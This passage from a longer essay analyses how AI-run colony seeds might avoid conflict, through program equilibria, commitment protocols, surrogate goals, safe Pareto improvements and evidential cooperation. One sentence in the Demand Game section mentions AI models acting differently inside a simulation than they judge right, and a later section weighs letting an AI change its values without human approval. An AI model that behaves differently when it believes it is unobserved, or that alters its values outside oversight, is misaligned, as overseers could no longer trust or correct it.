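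Other programs hold only if they can prove that the other side will hold. Two such programs will both hold, instead of waiting for each other forever, because of Löb's theorem, which also made it hard for an AI to approve its successor. If there were a proof that both programs hold, each would find it and hold. This can be proved from the programs' text alone, so by Löb's theorem there is a proof that both hold, and both programs find it and hold.

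Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, showed that four programs built on these different principles all cooperate with each other, given suitable settings. The program that cooperates only with exact copies fails to cooperate with any of the four. This supports basing a conditional pledge on how the other side would behave rather than on the wording of its rule. PrudentBot, one of the four, is designed to strike programs that never strike, whatever the other side does, so a seed bound to unconditional peace could be attacked by a rival that keeps the peace with everyone able to hit back.

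Strangers cannot safely assume that the code they read is the code the other side will run. Tennenholtz's players submit programs written in an agreed language to a shared computer. Two alien civilizations have no such computer, and neither can easily prove what code controls its weapons. The 2025 paper *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* uses language models to interpret an opponent's code without formal proofs. This could help each side read code in an unfamiliar language, but not detect a forged program.

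In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) call full transparency a strong assumption. Less transparency sustained less cooperation in their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, and with no transparency their model reduces to the ordinary game.

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, found that even with perfect transparency, some designs cooperate when one would expect them to fight, and others do the reverse. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a further problem with more than two players, in which a program that simulates two others can set off a growing "hydra" of simulations. If each program stops simulating and holds only 10 per cent of the time, every simulation starts an average of 1.8 more. Because sister colonies share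 a language and have chips their makers installed, they could use programs like these more safely than strangers could, but they would need a version that works for more than two players.

### Delayed commitments

The proposed boomerang protocol would give parties time to discover that their commitments clash. Every commitment remains tentative for a fixed period. Before the period ends, each party submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw its commitment. Only the party that committed later may make its decision depend on the other's. If two colonies have both demanded 60 systems, the one that committed later can submit "withdraw unless the other side withdraws", which avoids a war and lets it keep its demand if the other colony withdraws.

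For colonies 7.5 light years apart, the tentative period would have to last 15 years. After one colony publishes its demand, the other might publish its own almost 7.5 years later, just before news of the first arrives. The second demand would then take another 7.5 years to reach the first colony. At 1,000 light years, the period would have to last 2,000 years.

The protocol also needs an agreed record of who committed first, and it fails if parties can bind themselves in some other way. Earth's colonies could agree on a record and a common standard of time before launch. Strangers would have neither, so they might not agree on which demand came first. A seed launched with a permanent territorial demand has already bound itself outside the protocol.

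### Reasoning as if nothing were known

The updateless agents that Demski and colleagues studied can wait, learn, and still act on the best plan they could have made at the start, so they might seem to have no need to race. This ability protects them from careless commitments that overlook some ordinary contingency.

Updatelessness doesn't stop colonies from making incompatible demands. An updateless colony may conclude that it would have done best to ignore its rival's demands, because a rival that knew this would give way. If the rival reasons the same way, both are back in the game of chicken. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (DiGiovanni, 2023) makes this objection and adds that there is no strong reason to expect AIs to converge on similar enough ways of bargaining to agree on what is fair. DiGiovanni still expects that smart agents will probably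 avoid catastrophic conflict.

A colony can defend itself against bullies by sometimes refusing unfair demands. With the values in the first table, a colony that thinks half is fair could accept a demand for 60 systems with a probability just under three quarters and fight otherwise. The bully would then average slightly less than the 50 it could have had by asking for half. But this deters only a rival that knows the policy and adjusts its demand. Against a rival that has already committed to its demand, the colony fights about a quarter of the time and averages about 35 systems, when it could have had 40 by giving in.

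A colony may also encounter something its makers never imagined. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) describes a version of updatelessness in which an agent that becomes aware of a new possibility works out what it would have committed to had it known of that possibility from the start. A seed whose makers had never thought of minds living in interstellar gas could then extend its rule to protect such minds. But rivals could exploit this flexibility by choosing which possibilities to bring to the colony's attention.

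### Leaving the problem to superintelligence

If racing to commit is foolish, a superintelligence might be expected to avoid it. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, argued that there is no real time pressure. An agent only has to commit before it looks at the other side's commitment, so it can think for as long as it likes by refusing to look.

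The post also proposed a penalty that grows with the size of the overlap. Suppose each side claims 51 per cent of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49 per cent, plus another half a point of the other's share for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. Both end up with 47 per cent, so a small misjudgment leads to a small loss. If both claim *s* per cent, each ends up with 200 − 3*s*. When both claim 60 per cent, each keeps only 20, as in the war in the first table, and when both claim two thirds, they destroy everything.

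A day after posting, the writer put the chance that the solution works at 75 per cent, but three days later reported a possibly fatal flaw. The flaw is that each side would gain by adding an exception for rivals that had committed to an extreme demand without knowing about the exception. Giving way to these rivals avoids a fight, and it does not encourage such demands because the rivals could not have known about the exception. But if everyone adds the exception, committing blindly to an extreme demand becomes a winning strategy again. The writer now claims only that graded penalties might keep a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

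A colony bound by the draft clause could not use even this more modest version. The penalty destroys part of what the other side holds, and the clause forbids doing that to anyone who has merely claimed too much.

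## Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements

Designers may be able to make a conflict between a colony and its rival less destructive, even if they cannot stop the two from making incompatible demands. A Pareto improvement is a change that helps somebody and hurts nobody. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off, whatever strategies they started with.

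### The Demand Game

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, imagine two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert between them. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. For seeds, the countries correspond to the civilizations that launch them, and the commissions correspond to the AIs on board.

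| | B demands, army | B refrains, army | B demands, no army | B refrains, no army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A demands, army** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **A refrains, army** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **A demands, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **A refrains, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

A country without an army is at the mercy of one that has an army, so both commissions will raise armies. If both then demand the desert, their countries fight a war that leaves each with a payoff of −3.

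The countries can avoid this by changing their instructions. Each tells its commission to raise no army and to treat a clash of demands as if it were worth −3, although a clash without armies is really worth 1 to each country. The commissions now face the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same demands. If those demands clash, the result is a dispute without armies instead of a war.

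The false value of −3 is essential. If the commissions knew that a clash was harmless, both would always demand the desert. A country that would have won the desert unopposed and received 2 would then get only 1.

Let Π(*G*) be the outcome the commissions reach when told to play game *G*, and let *u* be the countries' own payoffs. A modified game *G*′ is a safe Pareto improvement on *G* if, with certainty, *u*(Π(*G*′)) ≥ *u*(Π(*G*)) for every country. The improvement is strict if some country also has a chance of doing better.

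Nobody needs to predict what the commissions will do. In the game's symmetric equilibrium, each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, and the change raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. If the commissions demanded it 90% of the time, the average payoff would rise from −2.24 to 1.

The argument depends on two assumptions. First, the commissions never choose an option that is worse than another no matter what the other side does, and removing such options does not change how they play. Second, they play games with the same structure in the same way. An AI might violate the second assumption by taking a harmless clash less seriously than a war, just as Anthropic's models took actions they would have thought wrong outside a simulation.

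Each country's instruction must also apply only if the other country has given a matching one. Otherwise, one country could keep its army and take everything. Strangers in space would find this hard to arrange, but Oesterheld and Conitzer show that one side can sometimes make a safe improvement alone. In their example, two robots share a resource, and the first guards it closely because the second is tempted to steal. The second robot's owner forbids it to steal and adjusts its goals so that it otherwise chooses as before. The first robot only has to know about the new instruction and believe it. It then no longer needs to guard the resource, and both owners gain.

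### A worthless hostage

A surrogate goal is a one-sided change of this kind. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in 2016 and Tobias Baumann named it in 2017, according to Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. In Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Alice fears that someone will try to extort money from her by threatening to kill her. She changes her values so that she also cares intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. An extortionist, Bob, can now threaten to make the sphere instead, and nobody dies if he carries out that threat.

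Designers could similarly make a seed and its descendants care as much about losing a particular metal sphere as about losing a colony. Suppose a rival demands 10 star systems from one colony and threatens to destroy a sister colony, which the first colony values at 30 systems. The colony gives in 80 per cent of the time. If it refuses, the rival carries out the threat and loses the equivalent of 5 systems in doing so. The rival would lose slightly less, 4.9, by destroying the sphere instead.

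| | Threat against the sister colony | Threat against the sphere |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's average gain | 7 | 7.02 |
| Colony's average loss, by its makers' original values | 14 | 8 |

The rival does slightly better by threatening the sphere. It has no reason to change its demand, because the colony is just as likely to give in. The colony has no reason to give in more or less often, because it has as much to lose as before under its new values. When bargaining fails, the makers lose a sphere they never cared about. They still lose systems when the colony gives in, and Baumann accepts that surrogate goals do not solve this part of the problem.

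The sphere must not be too easy to destroy. Suppose a tougher colony gives in only 30 per cent of the time. The rival would lose half a system on average by threatening its sister colony, so it makes no threat. But if the rival lost only 1 system by destroying a sphere, it would gain 2.3 systems on average by threatening the sphere, and the surrogate goal would attract extortion. Baumann therefore wants surrogate goals to make threats neither more nor less attractive. Making them less attractive is also risky, because threateners might punish the change by attacking what the colony originally cared about.

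One solution is to make the colony mind the sphere's destruction only when the rival would lose nearly as much by destroying it as by destroying a colony. But the colony may not know how much the rival would lose in each case. In *Surrogate goals and private information*, Baumann (2019) considers a threatener who alone knows how third parties would react to each kind of attack. Suppose the rival's private knowledge can shift the difference between the two losses by up to one system in either direction, with every amount equally likely. If attacking the sphere seems to lose the rival 0.1 systems less than attacking a colony, the rival will choose the sphere only 55 per cent of the time. A difference of half a system raises this to 75 per cent and a full system to 100 per cent, but each increase also makes extortion more profitable.

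The surrogate goal should also not distract the colony from its other goals. For example, the colony should not give up 30 systems to save a sphere from a stray comet. Baumann suggests a dormant goal, which matters only if someone makes a threat. The colony would then need a reliable way to tell threats from ordinary trade offers, which he thinks is quite difficult.

Surrogate goals work only against rivals who use threats to win concessions from the colony. A civilization that attacks out of fear wants to remove a danger, and destroying a surrogate such as a sphere would not do that. Nor would it satisfy an invader that wants the colony's star or a berserker that wants the colony dead. Surrogate goals therefore do little to prevent the first strikes that are the main reason for a non-aggression commitment, but they could limit the damage when two expanders bargain over a border.

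### Renegotiation

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, try to soften conflict without changing anyone's goals. Their players submit programs that can read each other, as in the games described earlier. A renegotiation program contains a default strategy and works as follows:

1. Check whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, follow the default strategy.
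2. If it does, work out what would happen if both followed their defaults.
3. If that outcome is wasteful, name another that is at least as good for both sides.
4. If the other program names the same outcome, carry it out. Otherwise, accept the default result.

In the earlier game of chicken over 100 systems, two expanders that both demand 60 fight a war that leaves each with 20. If both their programs specify an even split, the expanders get 50 each instead. But each program might specify a split that favours its own side, and then they fight the war anyway.

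DiGiovanni and colleagues get around this by having each program name a set of acceptable outcomes. If the sets overlap, a shared rule picks an outcome from the overlap. They prove that, under certain assumptions, each side can always include enough outcomes, without expecting to do worse as a result, to guarantee both sides at least the worst result each could get from an efficient deal. A deal is efficient if nobody can improve it for one side without hurting the other.

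In the chicken game, the worst efficient deal for either side gives it 40 systems, the same as it would get by giving in. A can accept any outcome that gives B exactly 40 and A at least 40, and B can do the reverse. These sets of outcomes overlap where each side gets 40 and 20 systems are left unused. Neither side ends up worse off than if it had fully conceded, and neither gets more by standing firm against a stubborn rival than by yielding. They may do better than this, but the proof does not guarantee it.

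The proof assumes that each side can read the other's program exactly, that they commit independently, and that they share a rule for choosing from the overlap. It also assumes that an indifferent side will choose to renegotiate. Each side must be certain that the other will not treat it more harshly for being willing to renegotiate or for accepting these extra outcomes. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that the ability to read programs can also do harm, because it makes aggressive commitments more believable and so more tempting.

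DiGiovanni and colleagues describe a renegotiated outcome in which two parties that would have fought over territory instead hold a lottery, each with the same chance of winning as in the war. In the earlier example, war was worth 60 to the old colony and 20 to the young one. A lottery with the same odds would be worth 75 and 25, because nothing would be destroyed. But the loser would still have to give up the whole region peacefully, so the lottery needs a binding commitment too.

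### Why a party might refuse

DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk in April 2026, gives three reasons why a party might reject a safe Pareto improvement even though it makes everyone better off. The party may fear that others who accept the improvement will then bargain harder, or that others who reject it will do so. The parties may also insist on different improvements, as when each program proposes a split that favours itself. For this last problem, Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest accepting whatever improvement the other side proposes, unless both sides could safely do even better.

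Harder bargaining is a danger, because an improvement is safe only compared with the strategies the parties would otherwise have used. Suppose each expander in the chicken game thinks the other is equally likely to ask for half or demand 60. Without renegotiation, asking for half averages 45 systems and demanding 60 averages 40, so both ask for half and get 50. If they know that renegotiation will leave them with 40 each instead of 20 when both demand 60, demanding 60 averages 50. Both then demand 60 and get 40, which is 10 fewer than they would have got without renegotiation.

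To prevent this, a party could refuse to renegotiate with anyone whose demands depend on the safety net. The agenda considers two tests for this dependence. Participation independence means a party makes the same demand whether or not the other side takes part. Foreknowledge independence means it makes the demand it would have made if it had known the other side would not take part. An expander that demands 60 from everyone, because it expects most rivals to renegotiate, passes the participation test but fails the foreknowledge test. When it meets a rival that also demands 60 and does not renegotiate, they go to war. DiGiovanni leaves open which test parties should use.

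Foreknowledge independence gives designers a reason to install a surrogate goal before making any other decision about bargaining. A seed that already cares about the sphere will make cautious demands because it does not want the sphere harmed. If its makers choose the demands first, knowing that a surrogate goal will later redirect threats from colonies to the sphere, they may make reckless demands. A rival that realizes this may keep threatening colonies instead of the sphere.

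The agenda also identifies gaps in the renegotiation proof. Parties might bargain harder against others simply because they use safe improvements. The published program also offers its fallback outcome too freely, which others could exploit, though DiGiovanni expects that making the offer conditional would fix this. He thinks advanced AIs will probably use safe improvements anyway, unless they or their makers first commit to something incompatible.

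### Promises that others can check

Altered values are hard for outsiders to see. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) therefore look for improvements that rely only on promises about actions, so that observers can tell afterwards whether the parties kept their promises (*Promises Made, Promises Kept*). Their main method is a token game in which each side secretly writes down a move and then reveals it. The moves have no effect by themselves, but both sides have promised how they will act for each combination of moves.

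In the paper's example, two countries dispute a newly ice-free seaway. If both send their navies, each gets −10. In the token game, the matching pair of moves leads to a coin flip between war and joint control, so each gets −4 on average. The other results also improve, because the countries can agree to options that neither would risk alone. Every payoff *v* becomes 0.6*v* + 2, which leaves the structure of the game unchanged, so the countries should play it the same way.

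This method cannot help the two expanders dividing 100 systems. A peaceful division already uses every system, so neither side can gain unless the other loses, and a formula of this kind therefore has to leave payoffs of 40 and 60 unchanged. The only formula that does so also leaves the payoff from war at 20.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, let players also promise to pay each other, destroy some of their own resources, or trade with an outsider. These additions, especially payments between the players, made safe Pareto improvements much more common in randomly generated games. Payments would not help the two expanders, for the same reason as before. A contract with an outsider could help, because such contracts work in nearly every game in which the total to be shared is not fixed. The expanders would sell a third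 party a contract whose payout depends on the result of the token game. A neighbouring sister colony might be the third party, but two strangers may know nobody they both trust.

### Strangers and siblings

An alien expander could not tell that the sphere matters by examining it, so the colony would have to explain, and the explanation might sound like a trick to protect its real colonies. In the first example, threatening a colony gained the rival 7 systems on average. Suppose the rival thinks that a colony lying about the sphere would never give in to save it. The rival would then do better to threaten the sphere only if it were at least 99.8 per cent sure that the colony was sincere. Even if it could destroy the sphere without any loss to itself, it would have to be at least 87.5 per cent sure.

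A colony's behaviour would not easily give observers that confidence. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* points out that observers learn what an agent values by watching what it does, but a good surrogate goal should hardly affect what the agent does. A colony could show that it cares about the sphere by guarding it as heavily as it guards its sister colonies, but this would use up resources. Aliens who saw the weapons around the sphere might also conclude that it was itself a weapon.

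The rival must also believe that the colony will keep caring about the sphere. Once somebody threatens the sphere, the colony would be better off deleting the surrogate goal, so designers have to make the goal as permanent as the non-aggression rule. A rival that cannot verify the rule cannot verify the goal either, but a mistake about the goal does less harm. Baumann notes that a rival that does not believe in the goal will threaten what it would have threatened anyway, and the colony will still respond to those threats.

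Sibling colonies can look up the surrogate goal in the design they share. They may also be able to use each other's programs to renegotiate, because their makers could have installed chips that report what software is running. If two siblings ten light years apart send each other their programs at the same time, each receives the other's ten years later. Each can then work out the result of the renegotiation by itself, without waiting another ten years for each offer.

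| Method | What the other side must know | Alien expander | Sibling colony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate goal | That the colony really cares about the object | Has the colony's word and behaviour | Knows the original design, but not whether the colony has changed it |
| Renegotiation | Which program controls the colony's actions | Cannot tell without hardware it trusts | Can check if the makers' chips are still secure |
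| Token game | Whether the colony kept its promise | Can see afterwards, if both understood the promise | Can see afterwards, and shares a language |

A shared design also solves a problem that Baumann raises about groups. Suppose ten colonies all care about colony A, but each cares only about its own sphere. A threat against A then puts pressure on all ten, while a threat against A's sphere puts pressure only on A, so a rival will prefer to threaten A itself. If every seed carries the same surrogate goal, all ten colonies also care about A's sphere, and a threat against it puts pressure on all of them.

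### What to settle before launch

Designers who want a non-aggression rule to last will probably forbid seeds to change their values. This could also stop a colony from ever adopting a surrogate goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda gives the example of developers who forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then kills all humans, nobody is left to approve a surrogate goal. A colony 1,000 light years from Earth would wait 2,000 years for approval even if people at home agreed at once.

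DiGiovanni suggests an exception that allows surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult anyone. This exception would be a lasting risk in a seed meant to last for millions of years, because a colony whose values had drifted could describe almost any new value as a surrogate. Designers would be safer installing the surrogate goal before launch and before fixing the seed's territorial demands. They could also add a renegotiation program and a rule that colonies set their demands as if nobody else would renegotiate.

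Designers would also have to amend the draft clause. As written, it treats destroying part of a settled system as an attack, but not destroying a sphere in an empty one. A rival could therefore destroy the sphere without risking retaliation, which would make threatening it too easy. If the clause counted this as an attack, the colony could respond with force, and the loss of a worthless object might start a war. Designers could instead forbid the colony from using force over the sphere and make the sphere so large or well armoured that destroying it would leave a rival about as badly off as attacking a colony and facing the response.

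The colony's designers cannot know in advance which object an alien civilization would understand, how much effort that civilization would need to destroy it, or which improvements the civilization would accept. Baumann considers an indirect surrogate goal, in which an agent cares about whatever object it would choose if it could work out all the details. With such a goal, a colony could study its neighbour before choosing the object, without changing its own values. But nobody can threaten a goal that is still undecided, so the colony would have to choose the object and explain it before bargaining began, in a language the two sides had only just started to share.

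## Evidential reasons to keep peace with strangers

Signals, renegotiation and surrogate goals all require some contact between the two sides. Evidential cooperation requires none. According to this idea, a civilization has a reason to be peaceful even towards strangers it can never signal to, because its own choice is evidence of what they will choose. The argument has four premises:

1. Many civilizations have to decide whether to attack strangers, and some of them reason much as we do.
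2. If we refrain, that is evidence that they will refrain too.
3. We do better if they refrain.
4. Evidence of this kind should guide our choice, even though our choice does not cause theirs.

The conclusion is that we have a reason to refrain, though a large enough gain from attacking could outweigh it.

### Two theories of choice

Philosophers have argued about the last premise since 1969, when Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem. In it, a very reliable predictor offers you two boxes. One is open and holds $1,000. The other is closed and holds $1 million if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. The predictor fills the boxes before you choose.

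Under causal decision theory, you should choose the act that will cause the best results. Nothing you do now can change what is in the closed box, so you should take both boxes and be $1,000 better off. Under evidential decision theory, you should choose the act that would be the best news about your situation. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, people who take one box average $990,000 and people who take both average $11,000, so you should take one. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) cites a survey of philosophers in which about 30 per cent would take both boxes and 20 per cent would take one. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to take both.

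The two theories also differ on a prisoner's dilemma against a near-copy of yourself. With the payoffs used earlier, striking gets you 1 more than holding whatever the other side does, so a causal reasoner strikes. But an exact copy in the same circumstances will do whatever you do, so holding gets you 3 and striking gets you 1. If a near-copy makes the same choice as you with probability *r*, holding averages 3*r* and striking averages 4 − 3*r*. An evidential reasoner therefore holds if *r* is above two thirds. The writer Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of cooperation superrationality.

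A causal reasoner can reach the same result if it commits before it is copied. If it commits today not to attack, it causes every copy made tomorrow not to attack either. Designers of seeds can do this for sister colonies, since the rule they write before launch goes into all of them. Oesterheld points out that such a commitment does not extend to civilizations that are not copied from oneself. The choice between causal and evidential decision theory therefore matters mainly for peace with aliens.

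### A worked example

Suppose a colony would gain 5 by striking a neighbour and would lose 100 if the neighbour struck it. Neither strike would prevent the other. The colony thinks the neighbour is 50 per cent likely to refrain if the colony strikes, and 60 per cent likely if the colony refrains.

| Colony's choice | Chance the neighbour refrains | Average loss from being struck | Gain from striking | Total |
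|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike | 50% | 50 | 5 | −45 |
| Refrain | 60% | 40 | 0 | −40 |

For an evidential reasoner, refraining from striking is worth 10 as evidence about what the neighbour will do, which is more than the 5 the colony gives up. A causal reasoner gives that evidence no weight, because the colony's choice doesn't affect the neighbour's. Striking leaves the colony 5 better off whatever the neighbour does.

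Refraining is better when *δL* > *g*, where *g* is the gain from striking, *L* is the loss from being struck, and *δ* is the amount by which refraining raises the probability that the neighbour refrains. Here *δ* has to be above 5/100, or 0.05. Oesterheld derives the same condition for two agents who can each help the other at some loss to themselves. If each is 80 per cent likely to do what the other does, *δ* is 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6, and the benefit to the agent helped has to be at least five thirds of the helper's loss.

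The example favours peace because a strike gives the colony no protection. If striking had more than a 10 per cent chance of preventing the neighbour's attack, an evidential reasoner would strike too. By Ou's threshold, a civilization that cares only about survival and whose strikes work 70 per cent of the time needs to be 70 per cent confident that its neighbour will refrain before it refrains itself. A rise in confidence from 50 to 60 per cent would therefore not change its decision.

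No experiment can show which theory is right. If you cooperate with your copy and both of you do well, a causal theorist can say that the copy would have cooperated anyway and you would have done better by defecting. A colony could divide its confidence between the theories. In the worked example, refraining is better by 5 on the evidential view and worse by 5 on the causal view, so the colony should refrain if it is more than 50 per cent confident in the evidential view. If *δ* were 0.5, 10 per cent confidence would be enough. This assumes that the colony can measure gains and losses under both theories on the same scale.

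### How alike the reasoners are

Oesterheld does not expect most aliens to resemble us closely. He supposes that 99.99 per cent of agents might be uncorrelated with us, but relies on the universe being large enough to contain many who are correlated. If our cooperation makes each of a billion others one percentage point more likely to cooperate, we should expect ten million more to do so.

A colony with a single neighbour does not itself benefit from peace among large numbers of distant civilizations. If refraining makes its neighbour only 1 per cent more likely to refrain, that evidence is worth 1 unit to the colony, while striking is worth 5. Ten million more peaceful civilizations matter only to a colony that cares what happens in distant places. For such a colony, they outweigh the gain from striking if each is worth more than half a millionth of a unit.

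Oesterheld argues that a theory of choice is compatible with almost any goals, so agents who want different things may still make decisions in the same way. But their choices are correlated only if they act for the same reasons. A colony that refrains from aggression because of the evidential argument therefore gains evidence only about the choices of others who have considered that argument.

Some correlations should not guide choice. In a standard example, a gene makes people more likely both to chew gum and to develop fatal throat abscesses, while the gum itself gives some protection. Among people with the gene, 89 per cent of chewers die, compared with 99 per cent of non-chewers. Chewing is evidence of having the gene, but people should still chew because it lowers their risk of death. Similarly, civilizations in crowded regions might be both more aggressive and more likely to have aggressive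 neighbours. A colony that refrained from aggression would then have evidence that it lived in a less crowded region, but refraining would not make it any safer.

Oesterheld replies that superrational cooperation depends on a different kind of correlation, in which two agents work through the same reasoning and so reach the same answer. He adds that even an evidential reasoner may chew the gum, because someone who decides by studying the evidence learns little about whether the gene gave them a craving. A colony would have to distinguish between these kinds of correlation with far less data, because it has no study of thousands of civilizations that explains why their choices are correlated.

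The result also depends on the reference class, the group of civilizations whose choices the colony treats as similar to its own. Suppose one in ten civilizations is run by AI, and one in five of those would make the same choice as the colony, while everyone else decides independently. If the neighbour could be any civilization, *δ* is 0.02 and the evidence is worth 2. If the colony knows that the neighbour is run by AI, *δ* is 0.2 and the evidence is worth 20.

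Even a colony that knows more about its neighbour must still decide how to describe its own choice. A man called Dennis would do best if everyone followed the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis", but by adopting it he would learn only that Dana, reasoning similarly, will make an exception for Dana. "Never attack first" is less self-serving, but a colony could also describe its choice as "never attack first unless the neighbour is growing quickly", and aliens in the same position might find that exception just as natural. Oesterheld suspects that there is no simple way to work out which choices are correlated. The problem is also circular, because each side's estimate of what the other will do depends on its own decision.

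### When one side is stronger

In one of Oesterheld's thought experiments, an advanced civilization finds a primitive one that cannot strike back, and the advanced civilization's leader is advised to destroy it for its resources. Oesterheld argues that the leader may still have a reason to refuse, because no civilization in the story knows which is the most powerful, and the leader's choice to spare a weaker civilization is evidence that a stronger one would spare the leader's own.

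This evidence may not be worth much. Suppose a colony values its survival at 100 and could gain 5 by destroying a weak neighbour, and there is a 20 per cent chance that a stronger civilization will one day find the colony. If sparing the neighbour makes that civilization 10 percentage points more likely to spare the colony, the evidence is worth 0.2 × 0.1 × 100, or 2. Restraint would be better only if the chance of being found were above 50 per cent.

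A civilization that knows it is the strongest has no evidential reason to keep peace, and this can undermine everyone else's reasons. In a line of players who can each help only those further down, the first gains nothing from cooperating because nobody is above it to help it. The second can predict that the first will not cooperate, so it has no reason to cooperate either, and so on down the line. If nobody knew their position, they would all cooperate. Oesterheld suggests that civilizations might hide partly to preserve this ignorance. Deterrence, by contrast, requires a rival to know that you can hit back.

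A colony's own choice also gives it little further evidence about its neighbour's choice if its telescopes have already shown the neighbour launching an attack, or passing up a hundred chances to do so. An updateless colony could still do what it would have committed to before it looked, but an ordinary evidential reasoner would not.

### Hostile civilizations

Hostile civilizations can also use evidential reasoning. Oesterheld describes a game for sadists in which the prize is time to torture somebody. If the sadists reason similarly enough, each should cooperate so that all of them get more time to torture. Two would-be conquerors might likewise leave each other alone because each would lose more from being attacked than it would gain from attacking.

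The break-even formula shows when this argument for restraint fails. If an attacker gains exactly what its victim loses, *g* equals *L*, and even a perfect correlation is only just enough. A berserker that values destroying others more than it minds being destroyed would attack even an exact copy of itself. If a share *h* of possible neighbours are hostile and decide independently of the colony, the evidence in the first example is worth 10(1 − *h*), so the colony should refrain if *h* is below one half.

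Restraint would be counterproductive if it were evidence that hostile neighbours would attack. Oesterheld thinks such negative correlations are rare, because evolution is unlikely to produce minds that reason as we do and then do the opposite. They also can't hold between every pair in a group, since if A always does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A and C always do the same. This limits how negative the average correlation in a large group can be, but one particular neighbour could still be an exception. A predator that understood the argument for restraint could also look for colonies that had accepted it.

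Civilizations that reason alike might also keep the peace only among themselves. Oesterheld says cooperators can exclude anyone who does not cooperate for evidential reasons, because doing so is no evidence that other cooperators will exclude the cooperators themselves. He warns against excluding anyone else. Even this rule could exclude a young civilization that has never heard of decision theory, and such a civilization most needs others to spare it.

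### Sharing the gains

Evidential cooperation can involve much more than refraining from attack. Oesterheld proposes that all cooperators pursue the same combination of everyone's goals, weighted so that each has the same expected gain. A civilization that wanted art might then set aside some of its stars for happy lives, expecting others who reason similarly to set some aside for art.

Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, turned this into a formal bargaining model. Each player has a type, which describes its goals and situation, and a belief about how common the other types are. With many players, what a player does for itself matters very little compared with what all the others do. A compromise therefore benefits type *t* if

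(share of other types) × (gain from each) > (share of type *t*) × (loss from each).

Suppose a civilization thinks that 90 per cent of similar reasoners share its goals. If each of that 90 per cent sacrifices 5 units, the sacrifice is worthwhile only if each of the remaining 10 per cent provides more than 45 units in return. Civilizations therefore have most to gain when they reason alike but want different things.

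In one of Treutlein's examples, two types have equal resources, and the benefit of spending on either type's goals grows with the square root of the amount spent. These are the results if each type thinks the other is equally rare.

| Believed share of the other type | Resources each spends on the other's goals | Gain over no cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% |
| 25% | 10% | 5% |
| 10% | 1% | 0.6% |

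The gain falls quickly because each type gives less and expects to meet fewer partners. It falls more slowly if benefits grow with the logarithm of spending.

Treutlein proves that everyone must maximize the same weighted sum of their utilities to reach an outcome that nobody can improve without hurting someone else. He objects to choosing the weights by putting everyone's utilities on a standard scale, because that can leave some players worse off than with no compromise. He prefers the Nash bargaining solution, which might serve as a focal point. Two civilizations could accept the whole evidential argument and still make incompatible claims, because they could differ on how to divide the gains. Suppose A could gain 120 if B gained nothing, and each unit B gains reduces A's gain by 2. Equal gains would give each of them 40, while the Nash solution would give A 60 and B 30.

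A ban on first strikes avoids this problem, but it is only one possible result. Treutlein uses the concept of a dependency equilibrium, in which each player's action is its best choice given what that action implies about the others. In the prisoner's dilemma, both sides holding back is such an equilibrium, but so is both sides striking. Peace is therefore consistent with evidential reasoning, but whether the players reach it depends on their beliefs about each other.

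Groups can also break away from a compromise. Treutlein shows that some players may do better by cooperating only with each other, and that two players' cooperation can leave a third worse off than if nobody had cooperated. He proves that a stable compromise always exists under two conditions. Each player's payoff must be the sum of what every player contributes separately, and those outside a breakaway group must respond in the way that hurts the group most while still pursuing their own goals efficiently. The first condition is reasonable for civilizations that can never interact, but the proof does not cover neighbours, because they can fight and the effect of one side's action then depends on what the other does.

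### Norms and threats without contact

Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, suggests that civilizations may be subject to norms they have never been told about. He defines a cosmic host as whoever's preferences and agreements dominate on the largest scale. The host might consist of advanced civilizations, superintelligences, the makers of a simulation we live in, or gods, and he thinks it probably exists. Its members might develop similar values because they had similar histories, or each might predict what the others would do and adjust its own behaviour accordingly.

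Bostrom argues that we would have both self-interested and moral reasons to respect such norms. A host might treat us based on how it expected us to behave, and we might come within its reach later. To explain the moral reasons, he compares us to a passenger who joins a sleeping compartment where everyone else wants the window open. He concludes that any superintelligence we build should be cooperative and modest, and might help to end conflicts among the host's members.

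He does not derive a ban on first strikes, and he allows that the members may be in conflict. He also leaves open whether civilizations would have equal influence or powerful ones would have more. Norms set by the powerful might do little to protect the weak. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the idea needs better support for its assumptions about alien rationality, expansion and similar ways of thinking.

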